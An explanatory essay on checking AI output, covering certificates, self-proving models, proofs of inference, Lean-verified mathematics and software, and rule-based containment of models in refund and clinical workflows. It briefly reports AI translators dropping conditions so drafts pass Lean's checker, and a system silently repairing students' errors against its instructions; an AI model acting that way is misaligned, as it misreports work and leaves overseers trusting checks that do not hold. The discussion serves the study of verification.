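A program can check whether *C* is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, by choosing a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and comparing *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. If *C* contains any error, the two results differ at least half the time, because each entry of *C* × *r* adds up a random selection of the entries in one row of *C*. One test takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute *C* the usual way. Twenty tests take 60 million and miss an error less than once in a million. A false sentence in a memo doesn't affect the other sentences in this way, so a reviewer who checks a few of them learns little about the rest.

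### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small language models to prove that their answers are correct. They call a model *self-proving* if it usually gives a correct answer and proves it to a fixed verifier. The verifier is an ordinary program that has been proved sound, so a user can rely on each accepted answer instead of on the model's average accuracy.

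Their test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the certificate is the pair −1 and 3, because

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 can be checked using the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6, and no common divisor can be larger than 6. A verifier that checks the equation and confirms that the claimed divisor divides both numbers can never accept a wrong answer.

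Amit and colleagues used models with 6.3 million parameters. In the simplest method, they trained a model on correct answers with accepted proofs. In a second method, they took a model trained this way and rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted its proof. In a third method, they instead added intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples. The last column follows from the others because every accepted answer is correct.

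| Training | Correct answers | Accepted by the verifier | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The most accurate model is the least useful to someone who can't tolerate any errors, because nothing shows which 0.2% of its answers are wrong. With the last model, the share of answers people must review falls to 4%, and all the accepted answers are correct. Most of the rejected answers are also correct, so people review them only because the model failed to prove them.

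The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply certificates, but not that this saves work, since an ordinary program can find greatest common divisors almost instantly. Each new ability also required its own model and verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this line of work depends on hand-designed verifiers. To use this approach on credit memos, someone would first have to write a program that recognises a correct memo.

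### Proofs that a particular model ran

Cryptographic proofs of inference use these techniques to show that a particular model produced an output from a particular input. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that makes any later change to them detectable. It then runs the model and records every intermediate value. Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, and the verifier can test those multiplications with random challenges. For other operations, the provider shows that each pair of input and output values appears in a precomputed table.

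Xia and colleagues found that proving the computation of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 times as long as running it on an input of 2,048 tokens, and 341 times as long on 1,024 tokens. Reported slowdowns for published systems range from 24 to about 1,000 times. If running the model on a memo costs 10 cents, an overhead of 250 times adds $25, the price of 15 minutes of an analyst's time at $100 an hour, and the analyst would still have to check the memo.

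The overhead will probably fall, but perhaps not to zero. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for each non-linear operation in a model and proved a lower bound that matches it up to a constant factor. Better engineering could reduce that factor.

Methods that give weaker assurance need much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that checks only the values along a path through the network. With the lighter method, the provider's commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the customer's check took 12 milliseconds, but the proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks training by repeating randomly chosen parts of the work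 and comparing the results, which adds 14.3% to the computation. It relies on a committee with an honest majority and on deposits that a cheating provider would lose.

Even a full proof can establish less than a customer might assume. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider could keep a model's advertised size but choose weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof would be valid because the large model did run. In one version of the proof software they tested, the proof wasn't tied to the values of the weights, so it still passed after someone changed them. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also reports that existing systems prove a rounded version of the calculation and don't directly show how close the result is to the exact one. The paper gives a method that does, for calculations built from additions and multiplications.

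A proof of inference doesn't show that the answer is true, because the genuine model can misread a filing. But it can help keep an earlier check valid. If the lender has sampled 90 memos from one version of a model and found no errors, a proof can show that the same version wrote today's memo.

### Where the gap closes or reverses

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He says training works best when people agree on what a good answer is, and when checks are quick, can run in large numbers, track quality closely and show which of two answers is better. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

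Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and most benchmarks are easy to check. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without easily checked answers would struggle to become popular, so few popular benchmarks could contradict it.

The law is about training, which needs correct answers to past cases. A lender can train a model on thousands of finished loans because it knows which borrowers repaid, but it doesn't yet know whether today's borrower will. An answer key, Wei's example of making a task easier to verify, has the same limitation because it doesn't cover the new questions people ask the system.

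The gap between checking and finding also depends on the exact claim. One input that makes a program fail is a certificate that the program has a bug. Showing that it has no bugs means covering every input, and a program that reads two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ of them. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. Anybody can check that the 11 fit in a proposed hexagon, but that doesn't show that no smaller hexagon could hold them. Some claims of absence have certificates, like the ring of relatives, and formal proofs, covered in the next section, can supply others.

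A summary of a company filing implicitly claims that nothing important is missing. A system can support each sentence by citing a passage in the filing, but no passage can show that the summary is complete. To check that, a reviewer has to read the whole filing, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A narrower specification helps. Code could check that the summary mentions every case listed under legal proceedings, though it would miss a lawsuit that appears only in a footnote about tax.

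Checking an answer can also take longer than producing it. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, while testing whether it is healthy would take years. A long-range forecast also takes a long time to check, and even then one outcome is little evidence of whether the stated probability was right. If a borrower repays a loan, that is consistent with both a 95% and a 70% forecast of repayment.

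Judgements of quality do not meet the first of Wei's conditions, because two experienced credit officers may disagree about whether a memo is well argued. A model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, so such an explanation cannot replace a certificate. Another model can grade the memo, but nothing guarantees that its grading is sound.

### Which parts of a memo have certificates

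The lender's memo contains examples of almost every case.

| Part of the memo | Evidence the system can supply | What a cheap check establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of $90 million | Location of the entry in the filing's data | The memo matches that entry | Whether it is the right entry, and whether the filing is accurate |
| Ratio of 3.0, below the limit | None needed, because code can recompute it | The arithmetic and comparison are right | Whether debt and earnings are right |
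| Largest customers have signed long contracts | A quotation and its location | The passage exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| The advertised model wrote the memo | A proof of inference | The committed model produced this text | Whether the text is true |
| Nothing important is missing | None in general | Nothing | Everything |
| The borrower will probably keep up its payments | None before the loan ends | Nothing | Everything |

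The ratio is no cheaper to check than to find. It simply costs almost nothing either way, so code can do both.

Premise 2 of the elimination argument is that every output either meets an exact statement or fails a check that takes almost no work. This design satisfies the premise for tasks where such a statement exists and a correct answer comes with a certificate, such as factoring, scheduling against fixed rules and copying figures from structured data. It saves work only if the system finds the certificate most of the time. The first self-proving model failed to do so for nearly 40% of correct answers, and at that rate people still have to deal with the answers that lack certificates.

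It also largely satisfies premise 4, that the guarantee survives changes to the system. The checker doesn't depend on how the producer works, so the lender can replace its model every month without taking a new sample of 90 memos. A worse model would cause more rejections but wouldn't let more errors through. The checker has to change only when the specification does, for example when the lender lowers its debt limit.

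Certificates don't help with premise 1 (the exact statement) or premise 3 (that inputs and surroundings match the design's assumptions). While working on Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked at collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof. The proof assumed that the two aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

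## Machine-checked proofs and the statements people must still read

The drone proof that Cook examined could have been flawless and still of little use, because it assumed so much about how the aircraft fly. Software can check a proof, but someone has to read the theorem's statement to find assumptions like these.

That software is a *proof assistant*, in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A formal proof is a certificate, like the factors of 8051, but it can support any claim that someone can state exactly and prove, including claims about every possible input to a program. The AI projects described below mostly use a proof assistant called Lean.

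### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Someone first has to define "even", for example by calling a whole number *n* even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The formal statement is then that, for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. The proof goes in small steps:

1. Because *a* is even, *a* = 2*k* for some *k*.
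2. Because *b* is even, *b* = 2*m* for some *m*.
3. Therefore *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m*.
4. By the distributive law, 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
5. So *k* + *m* is the number that the definition requires, and *a* + *b* is even.

A small program inside Lean, called the *kernel*, checks each step and accepts it only if it follows by fixed logical rules from a definition, an earlier theorem or one of three standard axioms. If step 4 ended in 2(*k* + 2*m*), the kernel would reject the proof.

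People rarely write out every step. They write short commands, or have an AI agent write them, and other parts of Lean expand them into the full steps. Mistakes in those parts do no harm, because the kernel checks the finished steps. But the kernel and the software around it must work correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean show a false proof as checked. Because such bugs are possible, careful projects also run a second, independently written checker.

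The statement has no such protection. Suppose someone mistypes the definition as *n* = *k*, so that every whole number counts as even. The kernel still accepts a proof of the theorem, but the theorem is now trivial.

### A sorting program with a valid proof

Suppose the lender asks an AI agent for a program that sorts debt ratios from lowest to highest, with a proof that it works. The obvious specification is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order, and the proof takes one line.

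Adding requirements helps, but several reasonable attempts still fail. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, the right output is 1, 2, 3, 3.

| Specification | Wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In ascending order | Empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, same length, every number from the input and no others | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
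| In order, each number appearing as often as in the input | None |

Anyone who ran these programs once would notice the problem, but an error in the lender's debt rule can be harder to spot. Suppose the rule that debt may not exceed 3.5 times earnings is written as "debt divided by earnings is at most 3.5". The two versions agree for every profitable company, so tests on profitable borrowers wouldn't reveal the difference. But if a borrower owes $90 million and lost $10 million last year, the ratio is −9 and the borrower passes. Under the original rule, the limit would be −$35 million and the borrower would fail. Lean's library also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a borrower with debts and zero earnings would pass too.

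### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving its roughly 8,700 lines of C code correct had taken about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods. Counting only those 11, each person-year covered fewer than 800 lines. The proof relied on the compiler and hardware working correctly.

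*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that 15 people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result about symmetry. A team led from Tsinghua University, using an AI system called FormaTheoria, took about seven months to formalise it and three later theorems that build on it. The second team could learn from the earlier formal proof, so the comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The system also stopped and referred anything doubtful in the sources to a person.

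Progress since then has been even faster. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to fix it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, containing 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 theorems.

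People did very little of the mathematics during those 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, set priorities and offered encouragement. But the agents built on Lean's main library (Mathlib), followed a published human proof and adapted 106 files from two other formalisation projects.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The 28.7 hours therefore don't include all the work of deciding what to prove.

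An even larger project needed more people. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have found all the finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version with 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the blueprint of 108 milestones that the agents received at the start.

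Most of the errors in the original proof were minor, but Axiom's team had to resolve 34 departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a claim in a 1986 proof of the theorem was false, and that Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a replacement. The kernel could show that a step didn't follow, and experts then helped find another argument.

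### Which statements people have to read

In the Fermat project, the agents wrote about 30,000 statements, and nobody has to read most of them. Some were false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove it. If the error had gone unnoticed, agents would have wasted time on the lemma, but it couldn't have entered the finished proof because the kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove it. A lemma that was true but too weak would not have been enough to prove the next step.

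Only the final statement and the definitions behind it determine what the project proved. Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that the final statement matched a reference version written using only Mathlib. The theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check its statement in a minute.

The classification takes longer to read because its statement contains a list. The list includes 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, the largest with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Each entry needs a formal definition. If one definition were too loose, it would admit groups that don't belong, and the theorem would be easier to prove and less informative. These definitions are a tiny part of the 43.1 million lines, but checking them requires someone who knows group theory.

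People also have to read an intermediate statement if they want to use it elsewhere. The Fermat files include versions of several famous theorems, such as one by Kenneth Ribet, but only in the restricted form this argument needs. The project's documentation warns that none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

A formal statement can be read carefully once, however many people or models then try to prove it. On lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, people can propose problems, which go through careful review before they join the benchmark, and software then checks every submitted solution. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem that passed this check against a statement written independently of the project. When someone else writes the statement, provers aren't tempted to choose one that happens to be easy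 to prove.

### One specialist and five AI agents

Hickey's project is the strongest evidence that the same approach works beyond pure mathematics. It covers a compiler, a small operating system, a processor design and a large body of number theory. Over 37 days, Hickey and five long-running AI agents made 2,087 commits (recorded sets of changes) to the mathematics files alone, and no incorrect proof entered the record.

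That last result follows from the design, because only proofs that the kernel accepts can enter the record. The project's log of other errors is more informative. Its numbering reached 256 in two weeks, with one number unused. The entries include claims that went beyond what someone had measured, outdated citations and mistakes in formal statements. The kernel caught some of these, and agents caught others by checking each other's work. Hickey sorted only the first 78 entries into types and drew no conclusion about which type was most common, so the log can't show how often the formal statements were wrong.

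Hickey read no proofs but still spent a lot of time on the project. Records show about 37 hours of active involvement over the last 4.86 days, or nearly eight hours a day. If that rate held for the whole project, Hickey spent about 280 hours on it. These figures are rough because they count gaps of up to 20 minutes as work. Hickey also reports spending more time on the project as it went on, and shifting from operating the agents to deciding what they should prove.

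To make those decisions easier to check, each proved statement came with a simpler restatement, and the kernel confirmed that the restatement followed from the original. The restatement may therefore be weaker than what the agents proved, but not stronger. It can be as simple as a test case. For the faulty sorting program, a reader could ask for a proof, from the specification alone, that the input 3, 1, 3, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, 3. No such proof exists if the specification requires only ascending order, so the request would expose the gap.

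The guarantee covered only part of the chip design. In the version submitted on 10 August 2026, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), or 31.9%, came from sources that the kernel had checked. The other 614 came from hardware code that agents had written without a kernel-checked proof. Different software checked the later steps from design files to circuit layout, because no general tool could bring those files into Lean. Hickey later submitted a revised design and hasn't measured the same share for it. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027, so nobody has tested a physical one.

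Hickey argues that formal verification used to be an overhead, but that fast, unreliable AI makes it necessary for productive work. The project gives no reliable figure for how much overhead verification adds. Hickey measured a ratio, then withdrew it the same day when a second run changed it by a factor of 52. One of the three runs put the overhead between 10 and 100 times, a range the original claim had ruled out. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

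### Programs that come with proofs

To deliver verified software, an AI system has to write a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets it. VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, scored the three separately. The best model at the time wrote correct code for most tasks and adequate specifications for about half, but proofs for fewer than 5%. The figure for proofs is badly out of date after the Fermat project. More recently, AI agents have also proved working code correct in Rinard's compiler optimisations and Hickey's compiler, though a specialist chose what to prove in both projects.

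For narrow questions, companies already avoid almost all of this work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an automatic solver that runs a billion times a day in the security controls for Amazon's S3 storage service. The solver accepts only questions in a simple logical language, which makes it predictable, and nobody has to write a proof. Once engineers have decided what to ask about a customer's settings, each further check needs only computing time.

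Machine-checked proofs take work to maintain. When the Fermat team moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 with the matching version of Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files (19%) needed individual repair. Rebuilding everything takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. AI agents can do such repairs, and nobody has to reread a statement if neither it nor its definitions have changed. This is good support for premise 4, that the guarantee survives changes to the system. But a library update can change a definition without changing the wording of the statements that use it, so any comparison of old and new statements has to include their definitions.

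For a program, the lender has to read the specification only once, and the proof covers every later memo. But each new mathematical theorem has its own statement. If an AI system produces a thousand theorems a week, someone who wants to rely on all of them has to read a thousand statements a week.

### How often AI-written statements miss the meaning

AI can also write the formal statement, but this may not remove the last human task, because Lean can confirm that a translated statement is well formed but can't compare it with the original. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI translates 227 statements from university textbooks.

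Their own system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, produced well-formed Lean for 198 of the statements. Three human reviewers examined the 67 that two AI judges had rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. At least 27% of the well-formed statements therefore meant something different from the original. This happened partly because the agent used Lean's error messages to repair its drafts. The repairs greatly increased the number of well-formed statements, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the judges' test of meaning. The agent can make a draft acceptable to Lean by dropping a condition that was causing an error.

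Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together produced about 430 well-formed statements. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of them, but a closer review found real errors in only 4, about 1% of the total. That figure is uncertain because AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, carried out the review, and they skipped the statements that the judge had accepted. When an expert checked 70 accepted statements from the older agent, 3 were wrong. If the newer models' accepted statements had the same share of errors, their overall error rate would be nearly 5%.

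Even a 1% error rate matters when a specification has many parts, because each part adds to the chance of at least one error. If a lending system relies on 20 formal statements with independent errors, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18% at a 1% error rate per statement and 64% at 5%.

Other studies also found errors that AI judges had missed. *FormalEvolve* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 judge-approved statements from each of three methods, which found 42 or 43 of each 50 to be faithful. Testa wrote in the March 2026 lecture slides *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI-written definitions and statements tend to contain more of these errors than human ones, and that people usually notice quickly when a definition has drifted from its purpose. Testa bases this on experience with a large project and gives no measured rate.

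Mistakes in the original text are especially hard to translate faithfully. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system corrected a student's small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes didn't match, even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong. A system that translated the lender's memos this way might repair a faulty argument and then prove the repaired version, while the committee read the faulty one.

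People still need to read the statements that turn out to be right. For *M2F* (2026), a human expert checked every theorem the system would have to prove in its textbook tests against the original text and found nothing to correct. The researchers didn't treat AI reviewers' approval as a guarantee, because those reviewers might make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statements.

### Legal rules as formal statements

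Lenders need formal versions of rules more often than they need formal versions of theorems. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model translates laws into a formal language and a small kernel checks the result. Questions about deadlines, taxes and eligibility often have a definite answer, which the system would prove follows from the formal rules. Other rules contain terms that people can reasonably dispute. For those, the system would certify that an argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the last, but people could still dispute the premises.

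The proposal builds on Catala, a programming language designed for laws, which usually state a general rule and then list exceptions. If one exception applies, the program uses it. If two apply, it reports a conflict, and if nothing applies, it reports a gap. Suppose the lender's debt limit is 3.5 times earnings, except that utilities may go up to 5 and companies with a recent default may not go above 2. For a utility with a recent default, the program would report a conflict, and someone would have to decide which exception takes priority. Catala has already helped find an error in the software that France's family benefits agency used to calculate payments.

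Translating into formal rules has the same weakness as translating theorems. Heydari and Leowald cite a test on French tax law in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala code 88.8% of the time, but code that sets a debt limit of 3.0 where the law requires 3.5 is also syntactically valid. Their kernel would check for inconsistent types, gaps and conflicts, and a wrong number may not cause any of these. They also cite work outside law that reached 99% soundness by comparing several independent translations. This comparison should catch random errors, but probably not a misreading that every model shares.

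An expert could read the formal version of each rule once, and that version would then apply to every memo. In Rhodes's credit agent, this could remove the repeated work for about two-thirds of the conditions. The rest would still need some judgement.

Heydari and Leowald suggest that the disputed area may shrink over time, drawing on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a court has ruled that the ban covers mopeds, because the danger their speed poses to pedestrians outweighs their recreational use. A later court that faces a fast motor scooter has to rule the same way. An ambulance involves a reason no court has weighed, so the next court can rule either way. Each such decision settles more future cases. But someone still has to decide whether a particular scooter is fast enough to be dangerous, and a formal system would need that answer as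 an input.

### Judging results that are already correct

A proof checker can't show whether a theorem is worth knowing. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 largely for this reason. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why they matter.

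STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely for 2027. The public list has 1,665, even though no author could appear on more than five. If only one member of the 99-person committee reads each paper, that is about 17 papers per member, compared with about 8 if the same committee had 800 submissions. The organisers blame AI for the growth, and other conferences in the field have grown by 50% or more in a year.

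None of the new rules requires a machine-checked proof, so the committee still has to judge correctness. Even if every paper came with one, the committee would still have to choose the most important results, and readers would still want to understand them. The Fermat proof passed a machine check, but Claude's assessment, which Anthropic published, describes it as "not readable as mathematics". The agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so the team removed them before release.

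STOC allows authors and reviewers to use AI. It requires authors to put their names on submissions, make them public and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

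## Confining a model within fixed rules and permissions

Most office work cannot be formally proved correct, because nobody can state exactly what makes, for example, a reply to an unhappy customer correct. Engineers can still limit the consequences of a wrong reply. The model remains fallible, but ordinary software around it restricts the form of its output, the order of the steps, the decisions it makes and the actions it can trigger.

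### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a shop refunds returnable goods for 30 days after purchase. On April 20, 2026, a customer asks for an $80 refund on headphones and attaches a photo of the receipt.

1. A language model reads the message and the photo, then fills in a form with the type of request, the product, the price and the purchase date.
2. A fixed workflow sends the form to the next program. The model can't skip a step, add one or repeat one indefinitely.
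3. A rule engine, which is ordinary code that applies written rules, confirms that headphones are returnable, counts the days since purchase, and approves or refuses the refund.
4. A permission check allows the payment only if it goes to the original card, is no more than $200 and is the first refund on that receipt.
5. The model writes to the customer with the result.

The form in step 1 follows a *schema*, an exact description of the fields an output must have and what each may contain. A model writes one token at a time, first giving every possible next token a probability. Software can remove the tokens that would break the schema before one is chosen, so the date field always holds a date and the request type always comes from the shop's list. A completed form therefore always has the correct format. But the model must enter a date even when the receipt is too blurred to read, unless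 the schema also allows "unknown".

Suppose the receipt says 03/04/2026. The shop is American, so the customer bought the headphones on March 4, 47 days ago, but the model reads the date as April 3. That is a valid date, so the form accepts it. The rule engine counts 17 days and approves the refund. The money goes to the right card and the log records every step accurately, but the shop has paid $80 it didn't owe.

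| Control | Errors it excludes | Errors it lets through | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Missing fields, invalid formats, values not on the list | A valid but wrong value | Software engineers |
| Fixed workflow | Skipped, invented or endlessly repeated steps | The right steps applied to the wrong request | The team that runs returns, with engineers |
| Rule engine | Misapplied rules and arithmetic slips | A correct decision about a wrong date, or a badly written rule | Whoever owns the returns policy, with engineers |
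| Permission check | Payments to other accounts or above the limit | A permitted payment that nobody owed | Security staff |

The surest fix is to stop asking the model for the date. Zowie's *What is Zero Hallucination Architecture*, a glossary entry from a company that sells customer-service AI, describes a system in which the model extracts only the order number from the conversation. A separate program retrieves the order, compares the purchase date with the return window, checks the customer's tier and the product category, and pays the refund.

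With that change, the model can no longer misread the date, but it can still pick the wrong order when a customer has placed two. Some facts, such as whether the headphones arrived broken, are only in the customer's message, so a database lookup can't replace reading it.

### What "zero hallucination" covers

Zowie describes the execution of business processes in such a system as "structurally incapable of hallucinating". The claim is reasonable for those steps, because no language model takes part in them, but it doesn't cover understanding the customer or writing the reply. Zowie reports 98% accuracy for answers drawn from a company's help pages, and 98% "recognition accuracy" at one client. If the shop's model misunderstood 2% of requests, the process would run correctly on those requests but with the wrong inputs. The structural guarantee also doesn't cover the more flexible mode that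 Zowie offers for unusual requests.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system with six layers. The system answers from approved documents, follows fixed workflows, verifies each output, declines to answer when the evidence is thin, logs every step and monitors quality over time. The verification layer relies partly on a language model as a judge, so despite the paper's title, the system can still release a false statement. The paper lists "containment is not elimination" among its limitations. Even in its case study of an insurer, which uses figures the paper says are invented, the hallucination rate falls only from 28% to 8%.

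Răduță and colleagues also tested a simple program on 2,700 real AI-written answers that people had already marked for unsupported statements. About 35% of the answers contained one. The program looked for each claimed value in the source text and checked the arithmetic. It caught 84% of the faulty answers, but more than half of its alarms were false. Those figures imply that it flagged about 71% of all answers for review, and that about 19% of the answers it passed were still faulty. Older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote the answers, so current models would probably make fewer errors.

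The program did best on text written from structured records, where it caught 95% of faulty answers and about a third of its alarms were false. On summaries it caught 48%. The judge distinguished faulty answers from sound ones much better than the program, and averaging their scores brought little or no improvement. However, the judge offers no guarantee, and "Using another model as the checker" examines how far anyone can rely on it.

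Răduță and colleagues argue that layers multiply their protection. If two layers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss only 1%, provided their misses are independent. The misread receipt shows how two layers can miss the same error. The researchers' program scores a value by whether it appears in the document, stands near the expected label, has a valid format and falls in a plausible range. The receipt shows 03/04/2026 next to the word "Date", so a program that accepts day-first dates would give April 3 full marks. Sellers of legal research tools have made similar claims, which the next section tests.

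In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) measured both the checks and the time they took. Their system drafts damage reports on medical devices for an expert witness in Germany. Before the model writes anything, a rule checker confirms that the required inputs are present. For example, to write a description of the damage, the model needs the device's category and either its type and serial number, or the party involved and a supplied description of the damage. After the model writes a section, other checks compare it with the source material.

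| Check | Problem planted by the researchers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied before writing | Missing required input | 100% |
| Pattern matching | Altered date, number or identifier | 83% |
| Pattern matching | Missing date, number or identifier | 90% |
| Text similarity | Invented statement | 72% |
| Text similarity | Missing statement | 65% |

Each figure comes from 100 test runs. A program can compare two dates exactly, but it first has to find both in running text, which may be why the second row is below 100%.

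The expert then wrote three reports with the system and three without it. Writing time halved and document research took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Total time still fell by 30%. One expert and six reports are too few to establish a general rate, but here the checks were added to the human review and did not replace it.

### Workflows and gates in practice

Some companies apply fixed workflows to much longer processes than a refund. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a system in which people approve workflow diagrams in advance. An AI agent can choose a diagram and fill in its details, and other software then carries out the steps. Each step has a contract, which lists what must be true before the step runs and what will be true afterwards. A proof checker would confirm that each step guarantees whatever the next one needs. In the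 shop's case, it would reject a diagram that could reach "pay refund" without passing "refund approved".

A year-long pilot at three clinics ran 8,728 workflows, of which 97.08% finished. The pilot used an early prototype without the contracts and proofs, which Morris and colleagues describe as "not yet in production". A run counted as finished when the clinic's record system accepted an order, whether or not it was the right order for the patient. Most failures had causes outside the workflow, such as a doctor lacking permission to place orders in a department. At the clinic with the most complicated permissions, only 88.9% of runs finished.

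Proofs would not have prevented those failures, and they wouldn't fix the misread receipt. Morris and colleagues list "correct execution over incorrect facts" among the system's limitations.

In a small pilot from September 2026, Afoud and Wu tested VReAct, the design with gates and model judges described at the start. They gave a small model five questions that each required four linked facts, and ran it with different combinations of gates, planning and judges. The pilot separates correct answers, *silent errors* (wrong answers delivered without warning) and abstentions.

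| Set-up | Scored runs | Correct | Silent errors | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent with a planning step | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gates, no planning step | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Gates and planning step | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Gates, planning step and model judges | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The first two set-ups never stopped on their own. They kept searching until they reached a limit of 12 steps or, in ten further runs without that limit, until the model's provider cut them off. The agents with gates either answered or stopped for a stated reason, which is much more useful to the program or person waiting for the result.

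The pilot can't show that gates prevent silent errors, because no set-up produced any. It also can't show that the gates caused the improvement, because the same set-ups included a separate control that blocked identical repeat searches. Afoud and Wu think this control alone may have prevented the endless loops. They report that repeated runs with gates gave the same results as the first ones, so ten runs provide little more evidence than five.

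Such gates can pass a wrong answer, as one failed question shows. The agent had to follow a chain from a person's birthplace to an explorer and then to the explorer's son, and it got the second link wrong. Every gate passed because each intermediate answer was the right kind of thing and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. In informal tests with larger models, agents stopped getting stuck and instead gave fluent answers based on a wrong link. Some of these answers were rejected only by a judge. Better models may therefore make fewer of the errors that gates can catch, so that a larger share of the remaining errors gets past them.

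### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

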